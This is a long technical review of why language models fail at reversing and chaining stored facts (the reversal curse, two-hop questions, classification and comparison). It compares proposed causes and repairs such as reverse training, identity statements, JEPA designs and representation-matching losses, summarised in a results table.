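Layer order explains part of the two-hop failure. It accounts for the small transformers' trouble with unpractised facts and the effect of freezing OLMo's layers, and probably for some of the errors that back-patching repaired. It doesn't explain why the model still failed on the invented couples after Balesni and colleagues put the facts in the right layers.

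Layer order matters less in classification and comparison. A rule about even months applies to everyone, so training on some people should be enough to put it in the upper layers. Layer order also doesn't explain why models compare birth months so much better than majors, since both comparisons need the same sequence of steps.

The reversal curse involves only one lookup, so it can't be caused by a second fact being stored in the wrong layer. A chain of thought also repairs reversal less well than it repairs two-hop questions, though it should repair both equally well if layer order were the cause.

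## Is the cause that a model represents an entity differently when reading it and when producing it?

When a company's name, such as "Halvard Tools", appears in the text, a language model's lower layers combine the name's tokens into a vector for the company, and higher layers use that vector to recall facts about it. When the model is about to write the name, its upper layers build a vector that makes the name's first token probable. Next-token training doesn't require these two vectors to be similar. If they differ, a model that has learned to give the company's name as an answer may be unable to use that knowledge when the name appears in a question.

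Let R(x) be the vector a model forms when it reads entity x, and P(x) the vector it forms when it is about to produce x. The facts about Dorrit Payne's employer and its head office then teach two links, and the harder questions need others:

| Sentence or question | Starts from | Has to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Training: Dorrit Payne works for Halvard Tools | R(Dorrit) | P(Halvard) |
| Training: Halvard Tools has its head office in Corran | R(Halvard) | P(Corran) |
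| Reversal: Who works for Halvard Tools? | R(Halvard) | P(Dorrit) |
| Two-hop: In which city does Dorrit's employer have its head office? | R(Dorrit) | P(Corran) |

The reverse question needs a link between two vectors, neither of which the original fact involved. For the two-hop question, the first link ends at P(Halvard) and the second starts at R(Halvard), so the network has to turn one into the other. The model can do this by writing the company's name and then reading it. Writing the name doesn't help with reversal, because the question already contains it. The account therefore correctly predicts that a chain of thought helps much more with two-hop questions than with reversals.

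Separate representations for reading and producing an entity could also explain why models don't learn reversal as a rule after training on many facts in both orders. If R(Halvard) and P(Halvard) have nothing in common, then a fact and its reverse have nothing in common either, so the network has no pattern to learn from the pairs.

### One vector for each entity

In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested what happens when a model uses the same vector for an entity whether it is reading or producing it. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on symbolic facts involving six relations, each with an inverse. Every entity was a single unit with its own vector, so the network did not have to build the entity from a name. The training data gave both directions of every fact about one group of entities, so that the models could learn which relations were inverses,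 but only one direction of each fact about a second group. They then tested the models on the missing direction.

Wang and Sun scored the models by mean reciprocal rank. A question scores 1/k if the right answer is in position k of the model's ranking, and these scores are averaged over all questions. They tested networks with 1 to 18 layers, using 2,500 to 100,000 entities in the first group, and the averages ranged from 0.81 to 0.975. A question scores at most 1/2 when the right entity isn't ranked first, so an average of 0.81 means that it was ranked first at least 62% of the time, and 0.975 means at least 95%.

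They then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and ten entities shared each token. Models trained to predict these names in the ordinary way had 0.0% accuracy on reversed facts, whatever their depth and whether or not they used the same vectors for input and output tokens.

So a left-to-right transformer can learn reversal as a rule, at least in a world without names. But a shared vector isn't enough by itself. In the one-layer theory of Zhu, Huang and colleagues, each word has a single vector for both reading and producing it, yet the model cannot reverse the last pair after training on all the others in both orders. The vectors in that theory are random and fixed, whereas those in Wang and Sun's models could change over 3 million training steps.

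The symbolic test was also easier than the one GPT-3 failed. Each entity appeared in about six facts, and Wang and Sun chose the direction of each fact at random, so nearly every entity was the answer to some training example, whereas the celebrities in Berglund and colleagues' name-first group never were. The reported scores are also slightly inflated, because they come from whichever saved version of each model did best on the test questions.

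### Similar names and mixed updates

Wang and Sun attribute the failure on named entities to two weaknesses. The first, inconsistency, is the mismatch between R(x) and P(x). The second, entanglement, arises because training on one entity also changes the vectors of entities with similar names.

Suppose a and b are the vectors of two entities that appear in the same training step. An MLP block in the lower layers builds both from the same set of weight vectors v₁, v₂ and so on:

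a = Σ αᵢvᵢ and b = Σ βᵢvᵢ

The numbers αᵢ and βᵢ measure how strongly each name activates neuron i. Training cannot adjust a on its own. It has to adjust the shared vectors, and this also moves b. If the activations stay fixed, a gradient step with learning rate η on the loss L changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(αᵀβ) ∂L/∂b

The first term is the change that lowers the loss for a. The second comes from b's gradient, and its size depends on αᵀβ, the overlap between the two activation patterns. For example, if α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), then ‖α‖² = 2 and αᵀβ = 1, so the update to a weights its own gradient by 2 and b's by 1. Training on a fact about Dorrit Marsh would then also shift the vector for Dorrit Payne, though they share only a first name. If the patterns shared no active neurons, αᵀβ would be zero and the updates would stay separate.

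The formula describes a single layer and leaves out bias terms and the residual connection, which carries a vector past the layer unchanged. Wang and Sun expect the distortions to build up as a network gets deeper.

### Predicting the entity instead of its name

To remove the inconsistency, Wang and Sun used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. An ordinary model predicts the tokens of the answer's name. In their version of JEPA, the lower layers turn each name they read into a vector, and the upper layers predict the answer's vector. Training rewards predictions that are closer to the right entity's vector than to those of other entities in the same batch, so the model has to make P(x) match R(x).

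With two-token names, this model could reverse facts it had seen in only one direction. The table gives its mean reciprocal rank, averaged over three training runs:

| Upper layers | 1 lower layer | 2 lower layers | 3 lower layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as lower layers | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.533 |
| 3 times as many | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| 6 times as many | 0.573 | 0.402 | 0.230 |

Deeper models did worse, as Wang and Sun's argument about entanglement predicts. Models also did worse when names overlapped more. When 20 entities shared each token, some deeper models scored almost zero.

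Wider layers, which make it easier for different names to activate different neurons, improved the scores a little. Replacing the lower layers with a memory layer improved them much more. A memory layer is extremely wide, but each name activates only a few of its entries, so two names share almost no weights. Extra capacity does not explain the improvement, since two ordinary wide layers had nearly as many effective weights (61.1 million against 61.4 million) but improved the scores less.

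The memory layer did not help a model that predicted names in the ordinary way. Separating the entities helps only once the model uses the same vector to read an entity and to produce it, so the inconsistency between the two representations seems to be the main obstacle.

The comparison with ordinary models isn't quite fair, because Wang and Sun scored the JEPA model by how it ranked vectors and never required it to spell out a name, the task the ordinary models failed. The design also depends on its builders' knowledge, since they had to specify where in the network the entity's vector would be and designed the memory layer for names and entities that match one to one. Wang and Sun acknowledge these limits, although the same design also worked on chains of stored sums.

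### The bridge entity as output and input

Balesni and colleagues speculated that a mismatch of this kind causes two-hop failures. In their example, a model that learns who Russ's spouse is forms a vector that makes the name "Hay" probable. When it learns where Hay was born, it starts from the vector it forms when reading "Hay". A two-hop question requires the model to use one vector for both purposes, and a vector trained to produce a name may be a poor starting point for looking up a fact about that person.

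Their attempts to reward the model for representing the spouse internally amounted to an early test of this idea. They added two auxiliary losses, or extra terms, to the training loss. One rewarded a vector at a given layer if the model would produce the spouse's name from it by stopping at that layer. The other rewarded similarity to the name's input embedding, the vector that stands for a token before any layer has processed it. Neither loss led the model to answer correctly about the invented couples.

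The second result is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems. An input embedding is a form the model reads, but a lookup in the middle layers starts from what the lower layers have computed from that embedding. A fairer test would use the middle-layer vector produced while the model reads the name.

### Replacing a single vector

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) ran that test on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The paper is a new preprint by a single author and covers two-hop questions but not reversal.

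Shi changed real facts instead of inventing people. In one example, Shi taught a model that Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, then asked for the official language of her country of citizenship. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 answered "Latvia". The main test has 213 questions of this kind, in which the first fact is new and the second is one the model could have learned in pretraining. The models recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts and 86% to 91% of the second facts.

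| Two-hop accuracy without written steps | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, before fine-tuning | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| New facts, ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| New facts, Shi's method | 71% | 62% | 63% |

To find out what went wrong after ordinary fine-tuning, Shi had the original model read a neutral sentence such as "This is about Latvia" and saved its vector at the last word. Shi then inserted this vector into one of the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, replacing the vector at the end of the phrase that describes the country and changing nothing else. On fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions, accuracy rose from 21–28% to 54–55% in Qwen2.5 (the ranges cover several fine-tuning methods). It reached 35–45% in Llama 3 and 45–51% in Qwen3. Inserting a vector for the old country or an unrelated entity gave at most 20%.

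The fine-tuned models could therefore still do the second lookup from a suitable vector, but their own vector was not suitable. At layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5, it resembled the new entity more than the old one in only 38% of the questions, up from 23% before fine-tuning, even though the model could state the new fact almost perfectly.

### Training the bridge to match

Shi's method adds a term to the training loss:

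‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the model's vector at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and e is the original model's vector at the same layer at the end of "This is about Latvia". The term falls to zero when the description and the name produce the same vector. A second term keeps the vectors for a few other people's countries from changing. The training data contains no two-hop questions.

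To test whether the target mattered, Shi changed only the target. Accuracy across the three models was 62% to 71% when the target was the vector for reading the entity, but only 25% to 27% when it was the entity's input embedding and 22% to 23% when it was the output vector that makes the entity's name probable. These results explain why the auxiliary losses of Balesni and colleagues could fail even if their hypothesis was right. The unsuccessful targets went into the same layer as the successful one, so the difference in accuracy came from the form of the vector rather than its place in the network.

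Shi also tried a target vector taken from a model that was about to repeat a name it had just read. This vector is ready to produce the name, yet it also worked, with accuracy of 49% to 67%, so one vector can evidently serve for both reading and producing. The problem with fine-tuning is that it rewards only the output, which a model can get right without forming a vector that the next lookup can use.

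Shi then tested the method on the experiment by Balesni and colleagues that links fictional people to real entities, such as Nadia Hassan-Virtanen to Scala. Llama 3 8B answered 17% of 1,380 two-hop questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, 16% to 22% with the two auxiliary losses, and 49% with the new method. The model scored 67% when the question named the real entity, so that is about the highest score any method could reach. This test did not include the invented couples, for whom both facts are new.

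The comparison with the models' original facts needs more caution because the main test allowed only ten tokens per answer. Shi notes that the untrained model often starts to reason aloud, while a trained one answers in a few words. To correct for this, Shi ran a separate experiment in which every model saw four examples of short answers. Shi restored Qwen2.5's original facts and trained the model on them again with the new method. This retraining added no information, but accuracy rose from 54% to 67%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 46%. If this result holds up, the models' pretrained facts are also partly stored in a form that the models can state but not build on.

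Shi also reran a method from Dai and colleagues (2026), which trains the middle layers to imitate the model's own later layers at the subject's name. Models trained this way answered 11% to 25% of the 213 questions correctly, less than with ordinary fine-tuning. This would be expected if later layers hold the output form. But after this training, Llama 3 answered only 7% of the unrelated questions it had previously got right, so its low score may be due more to general damage than to a badly chosen target.

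### A mismatch that does no harm

A model can answer two-hop questions even when its vectors for reading and producing an entity are completely different. Zhang and colleagues studied a small transformer that combined practised facts perfectly. They compared the vector it formed for a bridge entity in layer 5 with its vector in layer 1 when it read the entity itself. The cosine similarity was −0.003, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. The upper layers had learned, from two-hop questions in the training data, to start the second lookup directly from the output of the first.

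For this to work, the first lookup has to produce the same kind of vector for an entity whichever fact leads to it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by taking a two-hop question from the training data and replacing its bridge vector with one from another fact about the same entity. For example, if the question reached Halvard Tools through Dorrit Payne, the replacement might come from a fact about another employee there. Early in training, the swap usually made the model's answer wrong. Swaps between practised facts began to preserve the right answer at about the time the model started to answer new questions about such facts. Swaps that used unpractised first facts began to work later, when the model also started to answer questions that began with those facts.

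This suggests a narrower version of the account, in which the vector from the first lookup doesn't have to resemble the one the model forms when reading the entity, but the model must have learned to start the second lookup from it. If the model has seen the second fact only as a separate sentence, it has learned to look up that fact only from the vector it forms when reading the entity.

Sharing weights between the lower and upper layers, which let the model combine unpractised facts, also raised the cosine similarity of the two vectors to 0.81. The method also worked on ordinary-language sentences based on Wikidata, where accuracy was 74% to 79% when only the second fact was unpractised and 62% to 66% when both were. However, sharing weights also puts every fact in both halves of the network, so this success fits the layer-order explanation equally well. Shi's comparison of targets within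 one layer is better evidence that the form of the vector matters separately from layer order.

### Two kinds of identity bridge

A different way to connect the two roles is to train a model on statements that an entity is itself. These statements contain no information about the world, but they make the model produce the name it has just read. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) introduced the idea for two-hop questions in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, and Ma and colleagues adapted it to reversal.

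Both papers explain the effect with a one-layer model whose scores form a matrix, much like the toy model with four words. Suppose a fact or an identity statement sets a score to 1. Lin and colleagues add identity statements only for bridge entities, here Halvard Tools, which leaves one unknown score:

| Two-hop | Score for Halvard | Score for Corran |
|---|---|---|
| Given Dorrit | 1 | ? |
| Given Halvard | 1 (identity) | 1 |

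For reversal, Ma and colleagues need identity statements for both entities:

| Reversal | Score for Dorrit | Score for Halvard |
|---|---|---|
| Given Dorrit | 1 (identity) | 1 |
| Given Halvard | ? | 1 (identity) |

Many matrices fit the known scores. Under the assumptions of both papers, gradient descent favours one with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. This sum tends to be small when rows repeat each other. In either table, it is 2 if the unknown score is 1 and √5 (about 2.24) if the unknown score is 0, so the model tends to learn the right score, 1. These tables leave out the relation words, which help determine whether the model names a person, a company or a city.

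The theorems in both papers predict that a model will fail without the identity statements. Ma and colleagues' positive result doesn't contradict the theorem of Zhu, Huang and colleagues, because the two concern different training setups. The theorem covers a model that trains one combined weight matrix, whereas the preference for a small nuclear norm arises when a model trains two matrices and multiplies them. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) also proves that, in a simplified setting, two-hop reasoning requires identity statements, because the vectors for Dorrit and Halvard remain almost unrelated without them. This requirement can't hold for transformers in general, since Zhang and colleagues trained one that learned from two-hop examples instead.

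### How far the identity statements help

Lin and colleagues tested the method on two-hop questions by training GPT-2-style models on single facts and identity statements, with no two-hop questions in the training data. When there was only one kind of first fact, such as employment, accuracy on two-hop questions was close to 100%. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of kinds increased to nine, and modern architectures based on Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma showed the same decline. Smaller starting weights or a stronger penalty on large weights recovered much of the lost accuracy.

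The models did not learn a general rule that an entity is the same when read and when produced. When Lin and colleagues removed or corrupted some of the identity statements, accuracy dropped to roughly the share left intact, so each bridge entity seems to need its own statement. In the simple model, the answer comes from a direct link in the matrix from Dorrit to Corran, which Lin and colleagues call a shortcut, rather than from two successive lookups.

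They argue that large language models already have something like an identity bridge, because pretraining teaches them to repeat text. This may help explain why a pretrained model can sometimes combine facts from separate documents. But such a bridge can't be sufficient, since models can copy an invented name from a prompt as easily as a real one, yet still failed on the invented couples.

Reversal proved harder in a pretrained model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights on 100 random pairs of spouses. They first tried identity statements, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". The model never learned to name Bob's wife, and in about 60% of cases it answered "Bob". This can happen because, in the matrix, an identity statement raises the score of Bob given Bob at least as directly as it raises the score of Alice.

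A second version replaced the statement about Alice and had three parts:

- "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", repeated six times
- "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice"
- "The name of Bob is Bob"

The model then answered about half of the reverse questions correctly. Although none of these sentences states that Bob's wife is Alice, "Alice's husband" and "Bob" now lead to the same name, so the model can treat them alike and carry over the wife from the first to the second. Shi's loss is meant to have the same effect more directly, by pulling the vector for a description toward the vector for the name.

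The two papers therefore train models on slightly different things. In small symbolic models, a statement that the bridge entity is itself was enough for two-hop questions, but reversal in a pretrained model required a sentence that mentions the inverse relation and ends with the name the model must later produce. Training on that sentence also gives the model practice at producing that name, which Coda-Forno and colleagues found to be essential for reversal. Ma and colleagues did not test how much of the improvement comes from this practice alone.

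The result was also fragile in other ways. Accuracy was lower when the forward fact was repeated less. It was 55% with the best penalty on large weights but only 12% with a penalty half as strong. The length of the names mattered most. Accuracy was nearly 100% when each person's name was a one-token number, around 50% for ordinary two-token names and 10% for three-token names. Wang and Sun's models likewise succeeded with single units and failed with two-token names. The model has to write more for a long name, and the name's tokens are more likely to occur in other names, so these results fit both inconsistency and entanglement.

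### Rules applied to a remembered value

The same mismatch could affect classification. A model learns that October is an even month from text in which it reads "October". When it recalls that Dorrit Payne was born in October without writing the month, it has P(October), but the fact that October is even may be linked only to R(October). This would explain why GPT-4 could classify months as even or odd but was no better than chance at determining whether a famous person was born in an even month.

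It also fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that training a model to write the month before answering hardly improved its answers when it responded directly. The model had learned the rule from months it could read, and little of this carried over to months it only recalled.

With enough direct examples, a network should be able to relearn the rule from the recalled form, as the upper layers did in Zhang and colleagues' transformer. This seems to happen with months, where accuracy kept rising as the training set grew. But direct answers about the remainder of a major's score were still mostly wrong with the largest training set, which had about 500 people for each major and should have been plenty. A mismatch between reading and producing doesn't explain why the rule was so much harder to relearn for majors than for months.

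## Does a repair for one failure cure the others?

Failures on reversal and two-hop questions can look alike and still have different causes, so their resemblance proves little. Seeing which failures a repair fixes is a better test. If one defect causes all the failures, removing it should help with all of them. If a change cures one failure but leaves another as bad as before, the second must have some further cause.

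The test only works for repairs that remove a defect, and many don't. Suppose someone adds "Halvard Tools employs Dorrit Payne" to the training text. The model can then answer who works for Halvard Tools, regardless of why it failed before, but it still fails on the same question about any other company, because the added sentence supplied the answer without fixing the cause. A repair is therefore better evidence about causes when it also helps with facts whose answers it did not supply.

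### Training on text in both directions

The most direct repair for reversal is to train on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, compared four kinds of backward copy, which differ in the units that keep their internal order. One of them reverses single tokens. The other three would change "Dorrit Payne works for Halvard Tools" as follows, with a slash for the marker that separates random segments:

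| Unit that keeps its order | Backward copy |
|---|---|
| Word | Tools Halvard for works Payne Dorrit |
| Entity name | Halvard Tools for works Dorrit Payne |
| Random segment | for Halvard Tools / Payne works / Dorrit |

The model still predicts from left to right, and the backward copies are in effect a second language. When a copy keeps names whole, the model has to predict "Dorrit Payne" after "Halvard Tools", which it never has to do with the original sentence.

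Keeping names whole matters more as they get longer. On artificial facts with five-word names, models scored 0% in the reverse direction after ordinary training, 2% after training with copies reversed word by word, and 100% when the reversed copies kept names whole. Copies reversed in random segments reached 100% only when a segment could be as long as a name. When segments were limited to two words, the score was 22.7%.

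Golovneva and colleagues also repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's inverse-search test on the 100,000 synthetic biographies, with the questions and answers for half of the people mixed into pretraining. These are the accuracies on the other half:

| Backward copies | Full name from all six attributes | Full name from three attributes | Full name from birth date | Surname alone from all six attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
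| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Word by word | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Names kept whole | 99.0% | 87.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Random segments | 99.8% | 80.7% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

A repair designed for reversal thus took inverse search from complete failure to 99%, which supports the view that the two are largely the same failure. But the repair leaves gaps, such as the model's inability to name a person from a birth date alone. Golovneva and colleagues' explanation is that in a biography read backwards, the name comes after all the attributes, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together. Kitouni and colleagues trained a model with random blanks, which sometimes hid nearly everything except the birth date. Their model could name most people from their birth dates, though in a much smaller population.

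In the last column, a model that writes the full name correctly 99% of the time almost never gives the surname by itself, because it has learned to produce the surname after the first name. Models that can state a full birth date but not the year have the same problem. Reverse training evidently leaves a model dependent on the words that came before the answer in training. It adds a second order of the text, and the model comes to depend on that order too.

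The right unit again depended on the answer for the fictitious celebrities of Berglund and colleagues. After a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights was fine-tuned on name-first facts, its accuracy at naming the person rose from 0% to 89.7% when the copies kept names whole, and to 99.0% when they used random segments of up to 25 tokens. When the missing answer was a description, keeping names whole raised accuracy only from 4% to 6%, but random segments raised it to 70%. All these results look like the effect of practice at producing particular strings. Coda-Forno and colleagues also found evidence for this in models trained with blanks, which seemed to store separate forward and reverse entries.

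The effect was smaller with real text. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion weights and asked them to name celebrities, given the names of their parents. With ten attempts per question, a model trained on text in both directions succeeded 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a model trained with the same amount of computation on forward text alone.

Golovneva and colleagues did not test two-hop questions, classification or comparison. They did run nine general benchmarks, on which training with random segments averaged 48.8% and forward training on the same data averaged 47.5%. The backward copies therefore did no general harm, but these benchmarks don't separately measure the ability to combine stored facts.

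The repair may not carry over to two-hop questions. Both hops already run forwards, so a backward copy adds no link that the question needs. It would train the model to both read and produce each name, which might help if a mismatch between those roles causes the failure. But Karmim and colleagues' synthetic people already appeared in both roles, as the subjects of their own biographies and as friends in other people's, and the models still failed on two-hop questions about the held-out group.

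### Writing out what follows

Backward copies help with one kind of question. A more general repair uses a language model's ability to reason about facts in its prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) had a model write out what followed from the training documents, then added this text to the fine-tuning data. In one prompt, they asked for rewordings and implications of a single sentence, and included reversals among the worked examples. In another, they gave the model the full set of documents and asked for the consequences of one of them, so that it could link facts from different documents.

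They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash by comparing the probabilities it gave to a right answer and several wrong ones. Each question about the fictitious celebrities had four candidate names, and plain fine-tuning scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Whatever the description, the fine-tuned model always gave the highest probability to a name it had learned to produce in training. Adding the written-out implications raised its score almost to the maximum, about as high as putting the entire dataset in the prompt did.

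Another test used an invented hierarchy of 110 categories, described in 2,200 short documents. The added text improved the model's performance on both reversals and syllogisms (two-hop inferences), in many cases beyond what it achieved with the documents in its prompt. Questions remained hard when they were about categories that the documents mentioned only once, to name the parent.

The same repair therefore helped with two kinds of failure in one model. A common cause would explain this, but so would the presence of test answers in the added text. The text probably did contain some of them, because Gemini wrote it to state consequences as fully as possible.

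The number of sentences needed also grows much faster for some questions than for others. For the 100,000 synthetic people, stating the reverse of all six attributes takes 600,000 sentences, while stating who has the luckier major in every pair takes about 5 billion. Lampinen and colleagues tested sentences such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", but they asked the model to reverse a stored comparison rather than to compare two stored attributes.

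### Several failures in one model

Chaudhry and colleagues' 2026 study is the best check of whether added text removes a defect, because it tested several failures and repairs in the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They taught the model two hierarchies of invented categories and wrote out implications for only the first. They also used reinforcement learning to train one version of the model to reason in writing about the first hierarchy. They then tested both repairs with questions about the second hierarchy, which the model had seen only as plain facts.

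On the first hierarchy, written reasoning did much better than added text on syllogisms and on reversals that had another route to the answer. Added text did better on strict reversals, which had no other route. Chaudhry and colleagues think this advantage came from training sentences that exactly matched the test questions.

Results on the second hierarchy support this. Added text gave no measurable improvement over ordinary fine-tuning on any kind of question, including strict reversals, where it had helped before. Reinforcement learning without written reasoning did not restore the advantage. The benefit of written reasoning did carry over to the second hierarchy, though performance remained weakest on strict reversals.

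Shi reports a similar limit for CaKE, which trains a model on practice questions that another language model writes about each new fact. CaKE improved results on two-hop questions only when its training text already contained the answers. Karmim and colleagues tried nine mixtures of text, and none helped with people whose facts the text had not combined.

These results weaken the earlier Gemini study's apparent evidence for a common cause. Added text can repair both reversals and two-hop inferences because it can include the answers to both. When it includes neither answer, both failures remain, and written reasoning then helps with one far more than the other.

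### Putting the document back in the prompt

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) place the reversal curse in a wider class of failures. Their title refers to experiments in which rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. The rats ignored the food and water but learned where they were, and went straight to them later when they needed them. Lampinen and colleagues argue that models trained by adjusting weights mostly lack this ability. Such models learn what the current task demands, and often can't use other information in the same text when a different task needs it.

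One of their examples involves no reversal. They trained a small transformer on 4,096 codebooks, each of which assigns an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols. Some documents listed a codebook's pairs and others used the codebook to encode a message. For certain codebooks, some pairs appeared in the list but never in a message. The model could recite those pairs and encode with them when the list was in the prompt. When it had to encode with them from memory, its accuracy was close to zero. The input comes before the output both in the list and in the encoding task, so the direction of training doesn't explain this failure.

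Lampinen and colleagues propose a counterpart to episodic memory, the memory of particular events. The system keeps its training documents and puts relevant ones back into the prompt. In the experiments, the researchers chose the documents themselves and gave the model at least one useful document, usually among irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. The model then did very well on the codebooks and on reversed facts, both of which it had failed almost completely. Irrelevant documents alone did not help, and neither did a much larger batch of training examples.

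Retrieval helped less in other tests, with modest gains on a larger version of the category hierarchy. In a maze task, agents had to find objects that they had often passed but never had as a goal. Retrieval improved their success rate, but they still succeeded far less often than with familiar goals.

A model also has to be able to use a retrieved document. In the reversal experiment, one eighth of the training sequences contained a fact and its reverse together, which could teach the model to reverse a fact in its prompt. Without these sequences, accuracy on reversed facts was only about 12%, even with the right document available. On the codebooks, removing the corresponding examples left accuracy at about 6%.

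Retrieval can help with every failure in this report because all of them concern facts held in the weights. Once "Dorrit Payne works for Halvard Tools" is in the prompt, attention can find the company's name and copy the person's name from the same sentence. The model then no longer depends on the stored copy, which may be in one direction only, in the wrong layer or in a form unsuited to the next step. Retrieval should therefore work under all three proposed causes, so we can't tell from its success which of them is right, or whether there is only one.

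If a search engine has to find the documents, it again helps with some failures more than others. A search for "Halvard Tools" finds the sentence about Dorrit Payne regardless of word order, so reversal becomes easy. A comparison question names both people, so one search can find both biographies. But a question about the head office of Dorrit's employer doesn't mention Halvard Tools, so a simple search would find the document that names her employer but could miss the one about Corran. The system would need to read the first document before it could search for the second.

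### Can a model that reverses facts also chain them?

Wang and Sun claim that a model that learns to reverse facts can do a new kind of chaining, which they call parametric forward-chaining. The model works forward from known values and stores the results in its weights. Suppose it learns that X equals 5, that Y equals 3 and that X plus Y equals Z. It can retrieve the two values and add them, which gives it a link from 8 to Z. To use Z in another sum, it needs the opposite link, from Z to 8. If it can make this reversal while it learns, it can store the value of Z and use it to find the values of other variables in turn.

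One model combined a JEPA design, which predicts an entity's vector instead of its name, with a memory layer that keeps different names apart. In a test with a single addition, the model learned the sum for a new variable and then had to give that variable's value. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.718, so it ranked the right value first at least 44% of the time. Ordinary models, which predict names, failed the test.

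The larger problems had one unknown, three steps away from the known values. They averaged about 400 to 6,500 facts, depending on their size, and many possible paths to the unknown were dead ends. Wang and Sun trained their model on the facts and put the same facts in the prompt for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could reason at length before answering. Their model scored higher than both, and its accuracy fell less as the problems grew. Ordinary transformers trained on the facts failed throughout.

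The comparison is weak evidence of which system reasons better in general. Wang and Sun's model had learned the rules of this task from about 100,000 variables, and there were only 20 problems of each size. In the ten Gemini mistakes that Wang and Sun examined, none involved an arithmetic error. In seven, Gemini guessed without thoroughly checking its answer against the facts.

The result is more relevant as a case where one design repairs two failures. If a mismatch between reading and producing an entity blocks both reversal and chaining, removing it should help with both, and here it did. But Wang and Sun built the task so that every link in the chain needs a reversal, so it can't show that reversal helps when both hops run forwards, as they do in the question about Dorrit's employer. The chaining also happens over many training steps, as each new value becomes available for the next sum.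 A two-hop question requires a model to combine two facts in a single pass after training has ended, and Wang and Sun did not test their design on such questions.

### Which repairs work for which failures

The table below lists the main repairs and their effects on each of the five failures. "Untested" means a limited search found no published test. The wording row covers models trained on each fact in many phrasings, always with the same entity first. Its classification and comparison entries describe direct answers from models also trained on the task.

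Only the rows for wording and chain of thought have a result in every column, and both repairs work for some failures but not others. Varying the wording and sentence order fixed plain forward lookup but left accuracy on inverse search near zero. Chain of thought fixes questions that break down into forward lookups and does little for the others. Ma and colleagues took identity statements, which had been used for two-hop questions, and applied them to reversal. These statements come closest to a single repair for both problems, but in a pretrained model the researchers also had to add sentences that mention the inverse relation.

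Most of the gaps are in the rows for repairs that change how a model stores a fact, and these rows matter most for deciding whether the failures share a cause. The most useful missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could take a model whose reversal failure was fixed by training on backward copies and ask it two-hop questions about the same facts, or take a model trained with Shi's method and test whether it can reverse the facts it learned.

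| Repair | Reversal | Inverse search | Classification | Comparison | Two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many wordings of each fact | Fails | Fails | Works for months, fails for some questions about majors | Works partly for months, fails for majors | Fails |
| Backward copies, names kept whole | Works | Works with three or more clues, fails with a birth date alone | Untested | Untested | Untested |
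| Training with random blanks | Works | Works | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Written-out implications | Works, but fails on facts without added text | Untested | Untested | Untested | Works, but fails on facts without added text |
| Facts placed in the prompt | Works | Untested | Untested | Untested | Works in large models |
| Chain of thought | Mostly fails if there is no forward route | Fails | Works | Works | Works |
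| Identity statements | Works about half the time, with added sentences | Untested | Untested | Untested | Works in small models |
| Matching the vector for reading an entity | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Works |
| Predicting an entity's vector (JEPA) | Works | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested, but works on chained sums |
| Sharing weights between lower and upper layers | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Works in small models |
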